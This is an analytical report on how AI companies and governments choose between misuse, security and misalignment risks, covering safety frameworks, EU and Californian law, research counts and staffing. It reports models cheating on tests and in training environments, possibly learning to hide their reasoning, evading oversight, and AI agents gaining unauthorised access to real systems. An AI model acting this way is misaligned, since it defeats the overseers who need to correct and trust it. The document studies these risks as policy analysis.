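OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria but did not specify which it failed. It also said many of the remedies lay with society. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told the magazine the decision seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release and much vaguer than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI later included harmful manipulation in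 a separate framework that it wrote to meet legal requirements.

### Whether "measurable" favours misuse

Someone testing for misuse can assume that the user supplies the bad intent, and so needs to find out only what the model can do. OpenAI designs its tests on this basis, trying to approximate the full ability that the adversary in its threat model could draw out.

A misaligned model needs both the ability to cause harm and a tendency to use it. OpenAI's definition of "measurable" mentions only abilities. Tests of tendencies are less reliable, since a model may behave well because it has detected the test. The definition therefore favours misuse risks, and OpenAI's categories reflect this. OpenAI defines two of its research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity", but defines all three tracked categories by ability alone.

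Progress on safeguards against misuse is also easier to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared its results with theirs and completed the goal in October, almost three months early. A goal of making a model's aims trustworthy has no comparable point of completion, so managers who like to report completed goals will find more of them in work on misuse.

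A company can still track misalignment if it requires tracked risks to be measurable. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings depends on how much people rely on a system, what the system can access, and whether it has a moderate capacity for subterfuge. The company asks whether such a system could plausibly commit serious sabotage if something directed it to. Anthropic can answer this without knowing the system's aims, and then examine those aims when it argues that the system is safe. OpenAI could have written a similar threshold in 2025, so the measurability requirement doesn't fully explain why it left most of these abilities on its research list. It may also have believed that models at the time were too weak to be dangerous.

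There is a good case for requiring thresholds to be measurable, because if a company can't say what would count as crossing one, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise. The long argument over Anthropic's research threshold shows that this can happen even when a company is trying to be precise. Staff may also come to ignore a threshold so vague that almost any model might have crossed it, and the effort they spend on a poorly defined risk isn't available for one they know how to reduce.

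The requirement fails when the available test measures the danger poorly. xAI's 2025 framework set a numerical threshold for loss of control, which many other frameworks lack. A model could be released only if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. This is easy to check, but a model that lies 40 per cent of the time would pass, and how often a model lies is only loosely related to whether people could shut it down.

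In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the framework's 2025 version, Zvi Mowshowitz argues more broadly that a company is bound to fail if it defends only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially where models act by themselves. He also criticises OpenAI for dropping the search for unknown unknowns. OpenAI can revise the framework when a new danger becomes known, but he argues that the point of the old category was to prepare before anyone had identified one. His objection is strongest for highly capable models, which may find methods their testers did not think of. It is less useful to a manager deciding what to fund, because almost any project could be justified as protection against an unknown danger.

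Companies have kept poorly measured risks in their frameworks by requiring staff to show that a model is safe before they treat it as safe. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra on 7 August 2026, when it thought the model might have reached Critical, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had. Under such a rule, uncertainty about a model leads to more protection, and better tests can justify lifting restrictions. But a company will sometimes slow its work because of a danger that turns out not to exist. Managers can probably accept that more easily for one model near a defined threshold than for a category as broad as persuasion, where they might never gather enough evidence to lift the restriction.

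## How governments, laws and customers change the list of risks

A company may add a risk to its safety framework because a government or customer asked it to. Since 2023, governments have tested models before release, lawmakers in Europe and California have named severe risks that developers must assess, and defence departments have become customers. If these outside demands set priorities, companies should add the same risks soon after the rules change, and their work should change too. Companies' lists of risks did become more alike in 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence that their work changed. The companies had also helped to shape the demands.

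### Two safety institutes with new names

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI altogether. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave national security and crime as the reasons. It listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

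Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* disagreed, calling the new remit a significant departure. That description is fair for bias but not for misalignment, which the institute kept working on under its new name. In a statement ten days later, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In April 2025 its researchers published tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help. In July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic among the backers.

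Some critics suspected another motive. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) linked the change to AI companies' growing military and intelligence business. The government did have mixed interests, since the press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government that hopes to work with a company might test that company's models less strictly, though there is no evidence that this happened here.

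The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he told the new body to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. "Demonstrable" is an even stricter condition than OpenAI's "measurable", and in mid-2025 hardly anyone could demonstrate severe misalignment outside an experiment.

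CAISI still did some work that bears on misalignment. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it a role in research on interpretability and controlling AI systems. Later that year, CAISI staff described models cheating on its tests, for example by looking up solutions online. They mainly worried that cheating would make the scores unreliable, but finding a forbidden shortcut is also an example of specification gaming.

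NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the testers models with safeguards weakened or removed, which suits tests for misuse better than tests for misalignment. NIST also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Action Plan, so a change of government altered agreements that companies had already signed, although the terms are not public.

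The administration has since renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer check which risks it tests. The White House had recently asked its officials to report informally to one of the president's offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier report that three of them would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The cyber director might well push the testing further towards hacking.

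### Washington's tests for hacking

Hacking was already the centre of American AI policy by then. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an order of 2 June 2026 that combined stronger cyber defence with protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the testing scheme, in which security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The government asks participating developers for access to these models up to 30 days before they are first released to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The federation objects that the NSA director both sets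 the standard and applies it, with no outside check.

The White House finished the voluntary rules in August. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The June order had already made hacking the subject, so the rules' focus doesn't show that officials mistook a misalignment problem for a hacking problem. A hacking test also helps to show whether a model could escape a sandbox, though not whether it would. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the rules were still secret.

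The breaches broadened the government's demands. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which could apply to a misaligned model as well as a criminal customer. The administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

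### What European and Californian law requires

Legislators gave misalignment a clearer place than American security officials did. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way of complying with the Act. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

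- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: a model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
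- Harmful manipulation: a model helps to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. This requirement partly restores the search for unknown dangers that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

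Under SB 53, a developer's framework has to cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Without the law, a company worried only about criminals would have little reason to keep records of such incidents.

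### OpenAI's legal list beside its own

OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 and separate from its Preparedness Framework. The new document covers the code's four risks and sorts models into tiers of increasing ability. Its differences from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, written 13 months earlier, show what the law added.

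| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers; the upper two closely match the older High and Critical thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Studied, not tracked | Listed under CBRN, but OpenAI is still developing the threat models |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers; the upper two closely match High and Critical |
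| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Listed as "exploratory", with no defined tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Deception, evading oversight, autonomy | Studied, not tracked | Three tiers under loss of control, marked exploratory |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident |

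Some of the new text clearly came from outside OpenAI. Its definition of loss of control combines the European code's language about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. The much lower threshold for severe harm also comes from California. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the new threshold but fall well short of the old one.

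### Whether the work changed

OpenAI's announcement suggests that the new document mostly repackaged existing work. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies parts of the framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new document. Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, which none of the policy's four thresholds covers.

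Manipulation offers the strongest support for the view that the law changed only the paperwork. The law put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks, but the company still had no settled way to test for it before release and preferred to monitor use afterwards. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and real audiences, which a test of the model alone doesn't capture. But its investigators had already been tracking such campaigns for years, which suggests that the law has so far only relabeled existing work.

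The case is weaker for loss of control. Within 13 months, OpenAI went from having no thresholds for deception to describing the danger in tiers. At the second tier, a model can reliably avoid detection by several evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning, and can plant software flaws that survive expert review. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI wrote this before the summer's breaches, so the breaches can't have prompted it. But the company had already promised to develop its research categories, and might have done so without a law.

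For these tiers, OpenAI promises measures in proportion to the risk and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It doesn't attach particular safeguards to them, whereas the Preparedness Framework names safeguards for cybersecurity. If OpenAI delayed a launch because a model had reached the second tier for loss of control, that would be much better evidence that the law had changed its decisions.

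The duty to follow a published framework may even encourage companies to write vague ones. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex became a legal one in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Whoever was right, a company lawyer would learn from the dispute that a precise promise creates more legal risk than a loose one. Calling a tier "exploratory" is honest when the science is at an early stage, but it also leaves the company free to change its mind.

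Law may change security work more directly than capability testing. The European code treats a model that copies out its own weights as a kind of insider threat. OpenAI's section on insider threats likewise lists sandboxes that restrict models' outside connections, alongside staff screening and training. OpenAI could have built those sandboxes for its own reasons, but the code makes a security department formally responsible for a danger that alignment researchers used to raise. That department can then ask for money to meet a legal duty, without having to persuade executives that the model might rebel.

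### Government contracts and rivalry with China

Customers influence the list of risks less openly than legislators do. Businesses commonly expect suppliers to have security certifications, and OpenAI lists several, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Auditors use these standards to check how a company protects data and controls access. These checks help prevent theft but provide almost no evidence about a model's aims. A company that invests in what its customers want audited will therefore spend more on security than on alignment, even if its leaders worry more about alignment.

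Investors may add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its strongest hacking functions to trusted testers. This suits a company worried about attackers because it can still sell most of the product. A company has no similar way to withhold a tendency to deceive while selling the rest, because that tendency might appear in any task.

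The US military is a different kind of customer because it can also punish a supplier. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar Pentagon contracts. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute shows that a company can hold on to a concern even when doing so causes it considerable harm. It also shows that misuse by the government itself is the threat a government customer is least likely to ask a company to guard against.

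American officials also often present AI as a contest with China, which draws more attention to model theft and foreign cyberattacks. It influences testing too. NIST's agreements are meant partly to help the government understand the state of international competition, and in September 2025 CAISI published a comparison that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. A misaligned American model is harder to present as part of this contest. If officials believe the main danger is losing to China, slowing down to study such a model can seem to increase the danger.

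AI companies came to this view partly on their own, not just from Washington. Anthropic's first framework, written in 2023, covered theft, and Aschenbrenner says he warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies that same year. The view also helps the companies commercially, because it supports arguments for defence contracts and against strict regulation. This makes it hard to tell whether an executive who talks about China is expressing a fear, appealing to a customer, or both.

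### The cryptography findings

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, described two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

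Four months later the companies handled a more serious discovery differently. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before the announcement, they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Although they considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, both companies brought forward the move of their own systems to newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

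Government influence is clearest in the public announcements. The NSA made its own on 2 December, three days before the companies spoke. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and officials coordinated their efforts to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. But the companies might have kept their methods secret even without pressure from the US government, because the December weaknesses affected cryptography in use and security researchers commonly warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it.

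The companies also made the discoveries through their own tests. They said they measure their models' cryptographic abilities before release so that defenders have time to act. The government therefore influenced what happened after the discoveries more than the decision to look for them. Its influence still matters because the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and outsiders can't judge how it balanced those jobs when it advised on timing.

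Almost everything in the statement concerns outside attackers. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. They promised more safeguards on both internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks. They did not discuss whether a model that can find such flaws might exploit them on its own. That topic would have been out of place in an announcement meant to reassure the public about encryption, so its omission is little evidence of what the companies privately fear. The statement does show that a threat model centered on outside attackers is the easiest one for a company to share with a government.

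### Where the list came from

Anthropic and OpenAI both covered biological weapons, hacking and autonomous models in their 2023 frameworks, well before the European code, SB 53 or the renaming of the institutes, so the recent laws can't be why the companies first chose those risks. Government may still have influenced the choice. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves, and Anthropic published its framework two months later. But the companies had negotiated those commitments, and Amodei was warning senators about biological attacks that July, so neither the companies nor the government was the only source of the list.

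In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 others in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Officials and customers who read such a letter will probably ask AI companies what they are doing about hacking. When a company later reports that governments want it to work on hacking, part of that demand will have come from its own warning.

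Outside demand explains which risks companies list better than it explains their work on those risks. It accounts for the return of manipulation to OpenAI's documents and for much of the language companies share. It doesn't account for the depth of the work, because companies subject to the same rules still decide which abilities to test, what counts as crossing a threshold and which safeguard follows. For loss of control, companies make those choices almost entirely on their own, since neither the European code nor SB 53 specifies how much misalignment is too much. For biological weapons and hacking, governments supply tests, classified knowledge and sometimes contracts, which makes those risks much harder for a company to neglect.

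## How priorities turn into staff, compute and research

Safety frameworks and laws list risks but don't set how much a company spends on each. No leading AI company appears to publish a budget that separates security, safeguards against misuse and alignment, so outsiders must estimate the split from research papers, staff counts, job postings and a few figures on compute. These measures give different results. Published safety research leans towards alignment in a broad sense, although the frameworks of 2023 to 2025 tied their firmest safeguards to misuse and theft. Better evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic took people off other work for safety reasons and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

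### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a public archive of research papers, and kept papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, judging mainly by its title and abstract.

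| Category | Papers | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge an answer |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep a model's behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test for dangerous abilities, or for a tendency to use them |
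| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Measure and reduce models' attempts to gain resources or influence |
| Honest AI | 3 | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | Build systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove a model's ability to do particular dangerous tasks |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Create simple examples of deceptive models and test remedies on them |
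| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with one another |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned |

These categories describe techniques, so finding out which threat model the research served means sorting the papers again. If we count power-seeking, honesty and model organisms as aimed mainly at misalignment, that gives 7 papers (3 + 3 + 1). Safety evaluations and unlearning are closer to misuse and give 11 (9 + 2). The other 62 could serve either purpose. For example, robustness research can stop a user from extracting weapon instructions, and it can also stop a model from behaving strangely in a situation that did not appear in training.

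Misuse leads by 11 papers to 7 under this sorting, which would fit the frameworks of the time. But the lead depends entirely on counting the nine evaluation papers as misuse. Delaney and colleagues put three kinds of test in the evaluations category: whether a model can help design a weapon, whether it can copy its own weights to a new server, and whether it is inclined to do harm. Only the weapons test is clearly about misuse, and moving three of the nine papers to the other group would reverse the lead.

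| How we classify the nine evaluation papers | Mainly misalignment | Closer to misuse | Could serve either |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as misuse | 7 | 11 | 62 |
| Three as misalignment, six as misuse | 10 | 8 | 62 |
| All as misalignment | 16 | 2 | 62 |
| All as serving either | 7 | 2 | 71 |

Researchers pursue interpretability partly to find out whether a model is deceiving people. Counting its 19 papers as misalignment work would change the totals even more, making the original count 26 to 11. We therefore can't tell from the papers which threat model was dominant, but more than three-quarters of the published work went into techniques that a company could want under either one.

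The count is also out of date. In mid-2024, none of the three companies had published a paper on controlling untrusted AIs, the research that most directly treats a company's own model as a possible adversary. Within a year, Shah and colleagues had made this research part of Google DeepMind's plan.

### What the incentives predict

For each category, Delaney and colleagues asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They didn't assume that the companies chose these topics out of fear of any particular danger.

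Commercial usefulness explains the largest category of safety research well. Researchers first developed training from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much better at understanding what users want. A company with no threat model would have paid for it. Research on power-seeking has much weaker commercial support. Most of the danger lies in future systems, so customers hardly notice the work. A successful remedy might also make a product worse. An AI system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and those are the tendencies that worry researchers.

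Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. Customers rarely see the results, yet it was the second-largest category, and Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history. Chris Olah, who started the company's interpretability work, was also one of its founders, so this is the best sign in the count that the people who run a lab influence what it studies. It isn't conclusive, because good interpretability research also attracts skilled recruits and may help a company build better models.

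Delaney and colleagues left leaders' values out of their formal analysis. All three companies began with the stated aim of reducing large-scale risks from AI, but it is unclear how such a general aim would lead a company to prefer one research topic over another. Delaney and colleagues instead used the companies' incentives to predict that companies would remain slow to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless governments, universities or charities paid for the work.

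### A wider count, and what companies disclose

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) contributed to 383 of these, and six American universities contributed to the other 795. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers into eight subjects.

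One study found that company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias had declined. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise after release, such as persuasion, misinformation, or errors in medicine and finance. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6 per cent.

Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" for almost any adjustment made after a model's main training, including training from human feedback, so a paper on making a chatbot more helpful can count. Their findings are therefore weak evidence that companies mostly feared misaligned models. Their study also isn't a fully independent check on Delaney and colleagues, because they reused that team's dataset to help find papers on company websites.

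However, Strauss and colleagues also claim that when AI companies disclose risks, they concentrate almost exclusively on malicious use. The claim rests on a handful of company reports rather than a count of disclosures, and some of those reports were specifically about malicious users. Strauss and colleagues were also comparing malicious use with harm from ordinary profitable use, such as chatbots that encourage dependence, not with misalignment. The claim has become less accurate since September 2026, when OpenAI began publishing reports of misalignment in its own models.

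A company can plausibly publish both alignment papers and misuse warnings without being undecided about which danger is greater, because it has different incentives for each. A research paper brings its authors credit and helps the company recruit. A report on a hacking group warns other companies and shows governments that the company is watching for misuse. Neither kind of publication shows how many people did the work.

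*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) is the most recent count. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model judged from the titles alone whether each concerned safety. The safety share had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, who suggested that the people behind products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more. A company could then keep all its safety researchers and still see their share of its blog shrink. The author also cautioned that a company blog post is very different from an entry in an index of papers. Since the count doesn't separate misuse from misalignment, it can't show whether any company's threat model changed.

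### Secret work is not spread evenly

Companies have much better reasons to hide work against outside adversaries than other safety work, so published papers can give a skewed picture of what they research. For example, an article explaining how a filter recognises questions about biological weapons would help people get past the filter. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect robustness research to be especially likely to stay unpublished, whereas interpretability research is fairly harmless to share. They add that a company may withhold safety research because it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because its researchers don't want to spend weeks writing it up.

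Their definition of safety research widens the gap because it excludes both corrections to models already in use and technical measures that make models harder to steal. Their count would therefore omit work on weight security, probably the largest expense for a company that fears spies, even if the company published all of it.

A company might employ 20 alignment researchers who publish ten papers a year and 60 security engineers who publish none. Three-quarters of these staff work on security, but anyone who judged the company by its papers would conclude that it cared only about alignment.

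Even outsiders with access to a company may be unable to publish much of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a study based on extensive access. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The study was about how much AI speeds up research, so the redactions reveal nothing about safety budgets. But a rival could also learn a lot from a detailed account of how Anthropic divides its staff and compute, so an auditor of those budgets might meet the same objection.

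### Who counts as safety staff

Staff numbers should capture security engineers who never publish, if whoever is counting includes them. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated the number of people working on AI safety in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Olson called her figures "a rough estimate".

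Mentat adds that Olson did not define "safety" or disclose her counting method. The term could cover alignment researchers, red-teamers, content moderators and policy staff, who do very different jobs. The labs also vary widely around the average, from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI.

An earlier estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), put technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, then made what he called an intuitive guess, including only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Readers thought the numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. Even so, OpenAI's safety staff is unlikely to have grown from 15 to about 200 by the following March, so most of the difference must come from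 different definitions of safety staff.

Jobs that are hard to classify as safety work matter most for identifying a lab's threat model. An analyst who tracks criminals' accounts might count as safety staff under a broad definition but not a narrow one. An engineer who protects model weights might be left out under both, as part of ordinary corporate security. A company could therefore double its spending on protection against espionage without changing either count of safety staff.

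The Future of Life Institute came closest to asking for a useful staffing breakdown. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked companies to list each technical safety team, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, Frontier Red Team and safeguards groups but gave no numbers. Even complete answers would have left out most security staff, because the question covered only teams doing safety research.

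Two rough figures suggest that Anthropic committed substantial staff to security. Ladish put its security team at a few dozen people in early 2024, about the same size as the 40 technical safety staff estimated for 2025. The figures come from different years and methods, so they can't show which group received more money.

### What job postings can show

Companies have to advertise many jobs they would not otherwise discuss. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles at several AI companies by type of work for the research group Epoch AI. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 18. Research accounted for 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

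The growth in sales jobs fits Leike's complaint that products came first at OpenAI, and shows Anthropic moving in the same direction. It doesn't help explain how either company chose between risks, because Denain and Hutcheson did not report separate figures for security, safeguards and alignment. Only two of Anthropic's ten openings in government sales and one of OpenAI's ten were specifically for national security, which is a small number on which to base an argument about defence customers.

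Postings also show only the jobs a company wants to fill. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none. A sudden rise in security postings could mean that the company has become more worried about theft, or just that its security engineers keep leaving.

Job postings are useful evidence because they carry dates and describe skills. A researcher could collect several years of postings and compare how many ask for experience countering state hackers with how many ask for experience in interpretability. If the balance shifted soon after a new security chief arrived, while competitors' postings stayed the same, that would be much better evidence for the influence of professional background than a single headcount.

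### Anthropic's security drive

Headcounts and job postings don't show when a company takes existing staff off their work, which can cost it more than a year of hiring does. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, and gave it priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning, the work that makes models more capable, to help with safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

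For comparison, 150 people is two-fifths of the safety staff that Olson attributed to four companies combined in a count published about two weeks before the drive began. Someone who repeated the count in May might have found far more people working on safety at Anthropic, but most of them would no longer have been included by August.

The company gave three reasons for the drive. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that its usual access controls and monitoring were no longer enough. And it was adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it. The second reason treats the model, and not just outside attackers, as a possible source of harm, or at least as a user of company systems that nobody was watching closely enough.

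The work was mostly conventional security. Engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. They made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating, tightened the isolated environments in which Anthropic runs its work, and improved monitoring for unexpected activity on its machines.

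Several rival explanations for spending partly fit this episode. The security team led the effort and chose measures that security engineers know how to build, as one would expect if professional background affects priorities. But the team acted after a more capable model arrived, so the company may have had the same threat model all along and only then realised how urgent the threat was. Commercial incentives don't clearly predict the decision, because stolen weights would have been a serious loss for the business, but pausing most new features in a fierce market was also expensive.

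Anthropic made one of the largest known transfers of staff to safety work at any AI company, apparently without a written rule that required it. The company attributed the decision to its security team's judgement that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and did not mention any threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy as the trigger. Someone predicting Anthropic's spending from that policy would probably have missed the transfer.

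This account comes only from Anthropic, which published it on 31 August, a month after reporting that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had an obvious reason to emphasise how much it had already done, but it did admit that the drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

### The alignment work that looks like engineering

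Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks a model practises on during training, for about a month. If a task contains a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic had found that faulty environments contributed disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

Its staff had been producing environments faster than they could be checked. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each one, and the backlog grew. The company also found it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. Two months earlier, the company had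 discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating.

This was a substantial investment against misalignment, but almost none of it would show up in the usual measures. The people who owned the environments did much of the testing and repair, and they would probably be counted as capability staff. Denain and Hutcheson's postings from that March include an Environment Scaling team at Anthropic, which they list among the company's efforts to obtain training data. The investment took the form of delay and discarded compute, which counts of papers or staff don't measure.

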